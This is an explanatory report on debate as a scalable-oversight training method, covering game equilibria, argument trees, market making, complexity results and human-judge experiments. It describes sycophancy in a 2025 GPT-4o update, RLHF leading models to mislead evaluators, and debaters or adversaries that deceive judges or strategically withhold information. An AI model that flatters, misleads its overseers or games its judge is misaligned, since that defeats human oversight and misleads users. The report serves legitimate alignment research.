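# Debate equilibrium as a training target: arguments that persuade a human judge whatever the best counterargument

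## How two AI systems debate before a human judge

In AI safety research, debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge, and the system that the judge picks as the winner receives the reward. Other researchers use the word for a procedure in which several models discuss a question and then vote, with no judge or winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the training method to address a weakness in the usual way of training AI systems on human opinion.

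### Approval and its limits

The usual way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The score measures approval, which can stand in for quality when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them.

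In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Tests before the launch had looked fine, partly because the users who tried the update liked it.

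Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. Take a user who states a false belief, and suppose that the model, before RLHF, agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user. Light training against the reward model shifts that probability by roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting),

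where β stands for how hard the developers push for reward. A model that almost never agrees (p near 0) hardly moves. For any other, the sign of the last bracket settles the direction, so a slight lean among annotators towards answers that agree with them is enough, once the reward model has absorbed it, to produce more agreement with falsehoods.

It is less clear how far ordinary RLHF also makes models better at defending wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge a model's answers about long stories. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and people accepted wrong answers about 24 points more often. A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the code had cut the stories so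 short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. With the full stories restored and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critics did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their experiment suggests that RLHF can improve accuracy when whoever gives the reward can see the material the answer is about, but it tells us little about cases where they can't check the answer.

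People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise success at others they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. Debate is for tasks where they can do neither, because the answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to notice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons why direct human answers fail here: bias, missing expertise, and too little time and brainpower for a question like designing the best transit system. It also warns of answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways nobody easily sees. A system could give such answers without intending to deceive, since training on human ratings might leave it with no notion of truth apart from what people rate highly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, raises the same worry, that people may struggle to judge what AI systems do once those systems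 match or exceed them across many tasks.

A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong and just as hard to judge, so it needs its own critic, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that adding layers of explanation in this way had seemed ridiculous to him until the program AlphaGo became very strong at the board game Go. If each new layer looks for flaws in the one before, the process becomes a game between two opponents, and machine learning had just proved very good at such games.

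### The rules

The basic game of 2018 has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

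Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins. The debate doesn't end just because the judge is confident, since the judge may have felt sure after the second statement and sure of the opposite after the third. Alice also can't save her position by switching to Hawaii, because dropping Alaska concedes that Bali beat it.

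Unlike lawyers in a courtroom or students in a school debating club, the debaters choose which answer to defend. Both may defend the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also allows a tie, and predicts that ties will be common between strong debaters if truth wins, because a debater who disputed a true answer would lose.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But the debaters' reward depends only on the verdict, so a debater who wins with a falsehood gets the same reward as one who wins with the truth. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would require a test for honesty, which the designers lack. Without one, two debaters with a shared reward could settle on a consistent set of falsehoods and both be rewarded. Opposed rewards give each debater a reason to expose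 the other's falsehoods.

### Self-play, and what happens after training

Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters by self-play, the method used to train the strongest Go and chess programs. A single model plays both sides, so the opponents are evenly matched, and each faces a stronger opponent as the model improves. Speaking order still gives one side an advantage. To address this, the designers could have both sides speak at once, or run each debate twice with the order reversed.

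Self-play needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, so the plan is to train a separate model to predict human verdicts and have it judge most of the games. This relies on judging being easier than debating. Irving conceded in the 2019 interview that if the model judge had to reach human level before the debaters could start training, training the judge would raise the same alignment problem. He called the matter unresolved.

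Once training is over, the system can be used without a debate. The opening answer is a move in the game, and training has favoured opening answers that a debater could go on to defend against a strong opponent. A user can therefore ask a question and stop at the answer the system gives at step 2. This is the least demanding way to use the system, but Irving did not think it the strongest. The user can also simulate a thousand debates on the question and see which answer tends to win, or judge a debate in person. Irving expected debates to continue for important questions.

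### Best responses and equilibrium

The proposal depends on how the debaters play once neither can improve, which game theory describes in exact terms. A *strategy* is a complete plan of play. A game is *zero-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to zero. For example, if a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, a debater with a 60% chance of winning has an expected score of +0.2, and the opponent has −0.2.

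Suppose Alice chooses between a true answer and an attractive false one, while Bob chooses between searching her answer for flaws and praising his own answer. The table uses invented numbers for Alice's chance of winning, and Bob's chance is the remainder.

| | Bob searches for flaws | Bob praises his own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers truly** | 60% | 70% |
| **Alice answers falsely** | 20% | 90% |

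A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If Bob only praises his own answer, Alice's best response is the false answer, which wins 90% of the time, while the true one wins 70%. If Bob searches for flaws, her best response is the true answer, which wins 60% of the time, while the false one wins 20%. Searching for flaws is Bob's best response to either answer, since it lowers Alice's chance of winning from 70% to 60% if she gives the true answer and from 90% to 20% if she gives the false one.

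An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that if only one player changes strategy, that player gains nothing. In this game's only equilibrium, Alice gives the true answer, Bob searches for flaws, and Alice wins 60% of the time. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the players reach equilibrium only by choosing at random with the right odds.

When debaters take turns, each can see what the other has already said. *Optimal play* then means making the statement that leads to the best final verdict for oneself, given the best replies still to come. A debater finds this statement by reasoning backwards. If Alice speaks first, she can work out that Bob will search for flaws whether her answer is true or false, compare 60% with 20%, and give the true answer. Irving and colleagues use both terms, but they state their hopes for the game in terms of equilibria because debaters speak at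 the same time in some versions, and because a model of limited capacity may play as if part of the game were hidden from it.

If we change one number, so that flaws in a false answer are hard enough to show the judge that Alice wins 75% of the time with it even when Bob searches, Bob still does best to search. But Alice now does best to answer falsely, because 75% beats 60%. In the only equilibrium, she answers falsely and both players play perfectly. The definition of equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that perfect play is honest. That depends on the judge and on how hard it is to refute a falsehood.

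### The central claim and the hopes built on it

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support it with an informal game in which two people see a photograph and the judge doesn't. Alice says, truthfully, that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green just above or below it, so Bob must invent another explanation for why there isn't. Each invention has to fit everything else in the picture, and Alice needs to find only one place where it doesn't.

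If the claim is true, they hope for three more things. One is that in all equilibria of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, looking for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. This has to hold in all equilibria because a game can have several, and training might reach any of them. Real systems will only come near an equilibrium, and the paper says its argument for honesty near equilibrium is far from solid.

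Proponents of debate also hope that training can find approximate equilibria and stay there. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's summary for a general audience, acknowledges that self-play had worked well in Go and other games without any theoretical guarantee, but that nothing ensures debate will reach optimal play or correct statements. For instance, debaters that had become honest might forget how to answer a dishonest opponent.

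The remaining hope is that, at equilibrium, the debaters will be about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. If arguing well takes capacity that a model could have used to answer correctly, debate will produce weaker systems, and developers will be tempted not to use it. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so a strong model might do it anyway. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the cost of collecting human verdicts, which they acknowledge separately.

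They call the central claim empirical, to be tested in each setting, and testing continues. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training with a fixed, weak AI judge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions that the game is zero-sum but doesn't formalise or analyse this. The objection is a little harsh, because the 2018 paper does prove a theorem about optimal play when the judge is a computer program, though it has no proof for a human judge.

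*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a precise standard for success. A set of debating rules succeeds if, in every equilibrium of the resulting game, the debater who answers is right on almost all questions. The definition of equilibrium, however, refers only to the judge's verdicts, not to correctness. The judge follows only one of the lines of argument the debaters might have pursued, and the hope is that they still reach the conclusion they would have reached after hearing everything relevant. This leaves open what a win at equilibrium establishes about the answer.

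## What it means for an argument to survive every counterargument

An argument survives if its side still wins the verdict when the opponent raises the best objections available and both sides keep replying. The judge hears only a few of the objections the opponent could have raised, so the claim that an argument survives is partly about debates that never took place. Irving and colleagues picture those other debates as branches of a tree.

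### The argument tree

In the holiday debate about Alaska and Bali, each speaker could have said something else at any point. The *argument tree* contains every possible sequence of statements. A single debate follows one path through it, from the question to a *leaf*, where the judge gives a verdict.

The table shows four paths the debate can take after Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The passport exchange comes from Irving and colleagues, and the January exchange comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. This report adds the two replies about beaches to give Bob some bad moves.

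| Alice's objection to Bali | Bob's reply | What follows | Verdict at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | Alice has no answer | Bob wins |
| The passport won't arrive in time | Bali has nicer beaches | The passport problem stands | Alice wins |
| Bali is too hot | You prefer too hot to too cold | Alice says Alaska is warm in summer; Bob points out that it's January | Bob wins |
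| Bali is too hot | Bali has nicer beaches | The heat problem stands | Alice wins |

To solve the tree, we start at the leaves and work backwards. If Alice raises the passport, Bob can choose a winning or a losing reply, and he will choose the winning one. The passport objection is therefore a losing move for Alice, even though one path from it ends in her favour. The heat objection loses for the same reason. If these are her only objections, she loses whatever she says, and Bali beats Alaska. A strong Alice can foresee this and won't open with Alaska. As Irving and colleagues point out, if the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, Alice can win only by opening with the best one, because Bob will name a better one if it exists.

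We can now state the target exactly. Bob's answer survives if

for every objection x₁ there is a reply y₁ such that, for every further objection x₂, there is a reply y₂, and so on, such that the judge who has read x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … finds for Bob.

To win, Bob needs a good reply to every objection Alice could raise. If each speaker can choose among ten statements at every turn and each speaks three times, there are a million possible debates. Proving by brute force that Bob wins would mean showing the judge a winning reply to every sequence of objections, which still takes a thousand of those debates, whereas the judge of an actual debate reads only one.

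That one path is informative because Alice chose her objections in order to win. If she is good at predicting which objections will succeed and still loses, the objections she passed over would probably have lost too. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on all the ways the game might continue, but a single game between strong players is some evidence of which moves were good.

How much evidence Alice's defeat provides depends on how well she chooses her objection. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that some objection to Bali would win, and that Bob always wins if there isn't one. If Alice finds a winning objection 90% of the time when one exists, her defeat lowers the chance that one exists to about 9%. If she finds one only half the time, the chance falls only to about 33%. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* acknowledges that answers will get worse when debaters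 are bad at predicting which lines will win, but expresses hope that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are about equally good.

### When the debate stops

If a debate ended as soon as the judge felt sure, the winner might be whoever had just spoken, because the judge's confidence reflects only what the judge has heard or remembers. When Bob suggested Bali, the judge had forgotten about the passport, and when Alice mentioned the passport, the judge didn't know about the expedited service.

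Irving and colleagues therefore let the debater who is behind decide when the debate ends. If Alice is behind, she resigns when she doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. She has thought about what else she could say, which the judge can't do for her, and because she loses the reward by resigning, she has no reason to give up while she still sees a chance. But her decision rests only on her own estimate, so she will resign too early if she has overlooked a good objection.

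Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020) describes a judge who, after each turn, assesses the new argument on the assumption that nothing will defeat it. In Demski's example, a person who has found a $100 bill asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The person agrees. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The person changes sides again, and the second system concedes.

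Demski calls an explanation that defeats a proposal a *defeater*, and assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. In his version of the game, a debater who gives an apparently decisive defeater gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, while conceding scores 0. He chose these numbers so that a debater would rather concede than win back 1 point with a bad argument and then lose 2 when the opponent exposes it. These scores make the game no longer zero-sum, and after a discussion with a reader, Demski acknowledged that he had given little support for that change. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under either zero-sum scoring or Demski's.

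Real debates also have a length limit, so some will end before anyone resigns. Irving and colleagues want the judge's opinion to have settled by then, and they suggest checking this by asking the judge for an opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, debate isn't working on that question.

A debater can also argue that the question is too hard to settle in the time allowed. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a board game and a debate of 100 moves. Alice claims that the game would last longer than that. They play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold him off. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. Otherwise, she has shown that the outcome depends on moves the debate can't reach. The judge must reward such a claim only when the debater can defend it, because otherwise "nobody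 can know" would be a winning answer to every question.

### Why a debater can't change its answer

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is unnatural for Alice to lose because she switches to Hawaii. In an ordinary conversation, people learn from each other and revise their views. Hawaii may well be the best choice, since it is warm and an American needs no passport to go there. The judge learns from Bob's victory that Bali beats Alaska, but learns nothing about Hawaii.

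The rule makes sense because the debate exists to train the opening answer. If Alice could open with Alaska and still win by switching to Hawaii, training would reward her for opening with an answer she had failed to defend, and a user who later asked only for the opening answer would be told to go to Alaska. If switching loses, Alice learns to open with Hawaii next time. At equilibrium, where both debaters use their best arguments, she has nothing to gain from switching.

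Holding debaters to their answers also makes it harder to lie. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two search programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels. The honest player supported the correct digit, and the liar tried to make the classifier choose a wrong one. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the classifier chose any wrong answer, the honest player won 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. When the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest player won 85.2% and 88.9%, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits worked.

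Naming a digit in advance prevents the liar from changing its claim to suit whatever the honest player has just revealed. However, neither player could fake a pixel, and the classifier didn't have to interpret language, so the size of the effect may be quite different with human judges.

### The judgement that debate is meant to approximate

Debate needs a standard outside the game, because otherwise the best answer would just be whatever wins. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that an AI system should give the answer the judge would give with access to all the world's knowledge, as much time to think as they wanted, and help in seeing and avoiding their own biases. The article calls this *reflective equilibrium*, a term from philosophy, but questions whether it is well defined for real people.

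Reflective equilibrium, a settled state of one person's opinions, is easy to confuse with an equilibrium of the debate game, which is a pair of strategies. *Informed judgement* is a plainer name for what the judge would conclude under these conditions, which may differ from person to person. According to the article, people and cultures will probably go on disagreeing about some questions, and an AI system counts as aligned if it recognises such disagreements and either acts in a way that is reasonable whichever side is right or leaves the matter to further human deliberation.

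No judge can read every argument and counterargument, and debate is supposed to make that unnecessary. The debaters search the tree of possible arguments, and the judge reads only the path that matters. For this to work, the winning answer must be the one the judge would accept after reading the whole tree.

### Winning a debate and being believed

An answer wins the game if it withstands each line of objection separately, but it matches informed judgement only if the judge would accept it with all the lines in view at once. For winning answers to match informed judgement, the debaters have to find their best lines, the debate has to be long enough to play them out, and the judge has to decide each line as they would with unlimited time to think. Reading the rest of the tree must also not change the result, so an objection that Bob has answered has to stay answered and must not strengthen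 the other objections.

In practice, objections that have each been answered often still add up. The tree in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes small complaints about Bali, such as a longer flight, and the reply that they are insignificant. Suppose Bali's warmth is worth 5 points to the judge, and Alaska has eight small advantages worth 1 point each. If Alice argues for any one of them, Bob can truthfully reply that it matters much less than the weather. Bob therefore wins on every path, 5 to 1, even though a judge who had read the whole tree would choose Alaska, 8 to 5.

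Alice could list all eight advantages in one statement, but the rules make this risky. In competitive debating, a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater needs to find a flaw in only *one* of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. This lets a short debate stand in for a large tree. It also means that a case built from many weak points gives the opponent many points to attack, and the judge may conclude from one weak point that the whole case is weak.

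Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice should defend a summary instead. She claims that the eight advantages are worth 8 points in total, 4 for the first four and 4 for the last four. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob has to say which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After three splits they are arguing about a single advantage, which the judge can assess. If all her figures are right, Bob has no winning challenge, and the judge can accept the total without looking at the other seven advantages. With the same method, a judge who can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime could settle a dispute about how many primes there are below some enormous limit.

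This works when the considerations can be added together, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works otherwise. Suppose the eight advantages are eight enthusiastic reports from travellers to Alaska. The reports support each other if the travellers went separately, but together they are worth little more than one report if everyone was on the same tour during the only sunny week of the year. Bob can point out the overlap, but the judge then has to decide how much the eight reports are worth together, and looking more closely at any one of them won't help.

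For arguments about probability, Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They think this needs testing, since people often find such arguments hard to judge. The judge may also need to understand, before the debate begins, how to combine evidence, because a debater who relies on an unfamiliar method must first convince the judge that it is sound.

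### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposed a related game that aims directly at what a person would believe after hearing all the arguments. One model, called M, predicts what a human will conclude. A second, which we can call the adversary, looks for arguments that will change M's prediction. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows.

1. M predicts the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
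2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to move this prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
5. The human reads all the arguments and states a probability.

If pₜ is M's prediction after t arguments, the update rule is

pₜ₊₁ = M(question, arguments 1 to t + 1).

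The adversary's reward for its latest argument is how far that argument moved M's prediction, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. M's reward depends on how close each of its predictions came to the human's final probability, including the prediction it made before reading any arguments.

The name comes from prediction markets, where a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose "yes" costs 60 cents, "no" costs 40 cents, and a trader can change the event's probability. If the trader buys "yes" and raises the probability to 90%, the share is worth 90 cents, a 50% return. If the trader buys "no" and lowers the probability to 30%, the share is worth 70 cents, a 75% return. The trader can profit by moving the probability away from the price in either direction, so a stable price suggests that traders have no profitable way left to move it, or that it already accounts for whatever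 they could do. In Hubinger's game, the adversary is the trader, its arguments are the ways of changing the probability, and M sets the price.

The goal of training is a *fixed point*, a prediction that no argument from the adversary can change. Consider the claim that Bali is the better destination. An untrained M might start at 80%, drop to 10% after reading the passport objection, and return to 80% after reading about the expedited service. The adversary receives a reward of 0.7 for each change. But the human ends at 80% after reading both arguments, so M's prediction of 10% was wrong, and training will correct it. A better M stays at 80% when it reads the passport objection because it has learned that there is a good reply, so the adversary gets no reward for that objection. Once M's predictions are stable, developers keep M and discard the adversary.

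The reward works only if the adversary is *myopic*, meaning that it maximizes only the reward from its next argument. Hubinger worries that an adversary that planned ahead would release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. It might also mislead M on purpose, because moving the prediction straight from 50% to 90% earns 0.4, while moving it down to 20% first and then up to 90% earns 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0.

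When only the verdict counts in a debate, a losing debater has little reason not to risk a misleading statement, because a heavy defeat is scored the same as a narrow one. Irving and colleagues consider replacing the verdict with a score between −1 and 1, which would discourage such gambles if they usually backfire. Market making ends with a probability instead of a winner, so it uses a graded score from the start. However, its adversary has no more incentive to be truthful than a debater does, since it is rewarded for changing M's prediction in either direction.

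Market making also handles the eight small advantages of Alaska better than debate does. The adversary can present them one after another, the human reads them all, and M learns to predict the resulting preference for Alaska. Hubinger argues more generally that debate covers the best arguments for the two most convincing positions, whereas market making covers every position that could convince the human, so he expects market making's result to be closer to informed judgement. He concedes that under both methods the human may find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

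Market making requires the human to read much more than debate does. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that M learns, at best, what the human would think after reading a certain number of arguments. A debate with the same number of statements is meant to reach the conclusion the human would draw from an exponentially larger tree. If Alaska had 1,024 small advantages, two debaters could narrow a dispute about the total to a single item by halving the list ten times. In market making, a human who can check only one advantage at a time would have to read about each of the 1,024. Hubinger later revised the proposal so that the adversary can also consult M on other questions. An argument could then cite M's total for half of the list, but the human would have to trust that total without checking it. This may be acceptable for sums, because each half is a simpler problem than the whole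 and M can learn the simpler problems first, but many other questions don't divide so neatly.

There may also be no fixed point. If some argument could always change the human's mind again, M's predictions will keep changing, as the judge's opinion would in a debate that never settles. A prediction can also be stable only because the adversary is too weak. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a stable answer from M as one that accounts for all the arguments the adversary could present. If the adversary can't find an objection, M can't learn how the human would respond to it.

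Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models and no human. The same model played both the market maker, which gave a probability, and the trader, which argued for changing it. The exchange stopped when the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other or after ten judgements. This is a loose test of stability, since 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would pass even though the answer changed from no to yes.

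On average, models in the Qwen family gained between 6 and 10 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the benchmark. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on a test of common misconceptions and lost 1 point on a test of judgements about justice. Two of the five GPT models got worse on four of the five benchmarks. The experiment shows that some models improve their answers when a copy of themselves argues with them. It doesn't test whether M can predict a person's informed judgement, because the trader was trying to change the model's own opinion.

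## Why one counterargument is not enough

An alternative that takes less work than debate is to have an AI critic write one criticism of an answer, then let a person judge the answer after reading the criticism, with no reply to it. The judge may reject true claims or accept false ones, even when the critic chooses the most damaging criticism and the judge reads it carefully.

### How a single objection misleads

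Suppose a judge accepts a claim if they give it a probability above 0.5. The table shows the probability the judge gives each of two claims after reading each statement. The numbers are invented. In fact, Bali is the better destination for this judge, and the hotel is an hour's walk from the beach.

| Claim | Objection | Reply | Second objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali is the better destination: 0.8 | The passport won't arrive in time: **0.3** | Expedited service takes two weeks: **0.9** | None that helps |
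| Bali is the better destination: 0.8 | Bali is too hot: **0.45** | You prefer too hot to too cold: **0.7** | None that helps |
| The hotel is ten minutes from the beach: 0.75 | Guests say the walk takes an hour: **0.55** | They took the road, but there is a footpath: **0.7** | A landslide destroyed the footpath: **0.2** |
| The hotel is ten minutes from the beach: 0.75 | The hotel's website doesn't mention a beach: **0.6** | The website is out of date: **0.7** | None that helps |

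A critic with one turn will raise the passport objection, because it lowers the judge's belief the most, to 0.3, and the judge rejects a true claim. The heat objection would also lead the judge to reject it, at 0.45. But if Bali's defender can reply, the judge accepts the claim after either objection. The reply about the passport even leaves belief higher than it began, because it reduces the judge's vague doubts about whether the trip was practical. An opponent who foresees the replies and wants to leave the judge's belief as low as possible will therefore choose the heat objection, although it looked weaker, and the judge will accept the claim at 0.7.

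The false claim survives either first objection, so a judge who hears only one objection books the hotel. The judge's belief falls to 0.2 only after the opponent's second turn. The opponent couldn't have opened with the landslide, because the loss of the footpath wouldn't have mattered to a judge who hadn't heard of it. The defender had to protect the first falsehood with a second one that was easier to expose.

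Making the judge stricter or more lenient wouldn't solve the problem. After the critic's best single objection, the true claim scores 0.3 and the false one 0.55, so any threshold low enough to accept the true claim also accepts the false one. Training on these verdicts would reward the critic most for objections that sound fatal, whether or not they can be answered, and would reward the answering model for claims whose flaws take two turns to expose.

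### What each extra turn adds in theory

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, gives a way to measure what longer exchanges add. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They ask which yes-or-no questions H could settle with help from debaters of unlimited computing power.

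In the table, q is the question, Alice argues for "yes" and chooses x, and Bob argues for "no" and chooses y.

| What the judge reads | The answer is "yes" if | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) accepts | P | Imitating human answers |
| One statement | there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP | Rewarding answers that people approve |
| A statement and a reply | there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P | A two-turn game |
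| n alternating statements | there is an x₁ such that for all y₁ there is an x₂ …, and H accepts | ΣₙP | An n-turn game |
| As many statements as a polynomial in the question's length allows | the same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE | Full debate |

*P* contains the questions the judge can answer unaided, such as whether a given number is prime. *NP* contains questions whose solutions the judge can check but may be unable to find, such as how to fill in a very large sudoku grid.

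One problem in *Σ₂P* is deciding whether an electronic circuit could be replaced by a smaller one that does the same job. If Alice shows a smaller circuit, the judge can't try every possible input to check that both circuits always give the same output. Bob can look for an input on which they differ, and the judge then has to test only that one. If Alice's circuit is right, no such input exists and she wins.

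*PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a board game under perfect play, provided the game has a reasonable limit on its length. The computer can explore one sequence of moves at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, although working through them all might take longer than the age of the universe.

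Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook result that any such problem can be rewritten in the form "there is an x₁ such that for all y₁ there is an x₂ …", followed by a condition that is quick to check. Alice chooses the values after "there is", and Bob chooses those after "for all". If the whole statement is true, Alice can make the condition hold whatever Bob chooses, and if it is false, Bob can make the condition fail whatever Alice chooses. The judge only has to check the condition at the end.

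One criticism without a reply corresponds to the two-statement game. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same complexity classes to describe training methods. If people only have to recognise valid criticisms, training can reach Σ₂P. To reach the next class, a model would have to criticise those criticisms, and people would evaluate what it wrote.

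The theorem holds whether or not these classes differ, but each extra turn lets the judge settle more questions only if they do, and nobody has proved that they do. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that even P ≠ NP, which almost all specialists believe, is unproved. If it were false, all the classes with a fixed number of turns would equal P, and a judge could in principle do without debates of fixed length. The theory also describes how difficulty grows as questions get longer, so it reveals little about any particular question. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy, since real debaters have limited computing power and human judges make mistakes that H doesn't.

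### Counting primes with a judge who can't count them

Irving and colleagues also apply the halving method, described above for Alaska's small advantages, to counting primes. A small example shows why the method takes many turns. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but Alice claims there are nine. The judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but can't do the whole count.

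| Disputed range | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 1–10 has 4, and 11–20 has 5 | 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 11–15 has 2, and 16–20 has 3 | 16–20 |
| 16–20 | 3 | 16–18 has 2, and 19–20 has 1 | 16–18 |
| 16–18 | 2 | 16–17 has 1, and 18 has 1 | 18 |

The judge now has to decide whether 18 is prime. It is 2 × 9, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't have removed it, because the judge would notice if her figures didn't add up. If she had said eight at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

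With only one objection, Bob could have said that there are four primes between 11 and 20, not five. He would have been right, but the judge would have had two opposing claims and no way to choose between them.

A trillion is roughly 2⁴⁰, so halving a range of a trillion numbers takes 40 rounds to get down to a single number. With only four rounds, Alice would have to split each range into 1,024 parts, because 1,024⁴ = 2⁴⁰. With two rounds she would need about a million parts, and with one she would have to tell the judge about each of the trillion numbers. More rounds reduce how much the judge has to read, but the debaters still have to do all the work, because Alice must know the true count to defend it and Bob must know which half is wrong. For numbers 200 binary digits long, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far beyond any computer. The theorem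 assumes the debaters can do this computation.

The same procedure can settle disputes about any long calculation in which each step follows from the last. Alice gives the state at the end and halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. The procedure breaks down when chance is involved. In a simulation of next month's weather, Alice could choose every random gust so that each looks reasonable but together they produce a hurricane that almost no fair simulation would contain. Bob can't point to a wrong step, because there isn't one. He might show that the gusts favour one direction suspiciously often, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists, and they leave the problem open.

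### Short exchanges with human judges

In the prime debate, the judge can check the final claim with certainty. Researchers have had more trouble showing that a reply helps in experiments with people and ordinary language.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues began with one argument on each side. They took multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for an assigned answer, each with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their assigned answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers who had only 90 seconds with the story.

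Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, with an accuracy of 72 to 74%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Their accuracy was 68 to 72% when they also saw the arguments, and 63 to 70% when they had only the story. Judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and had decided to ignore them.

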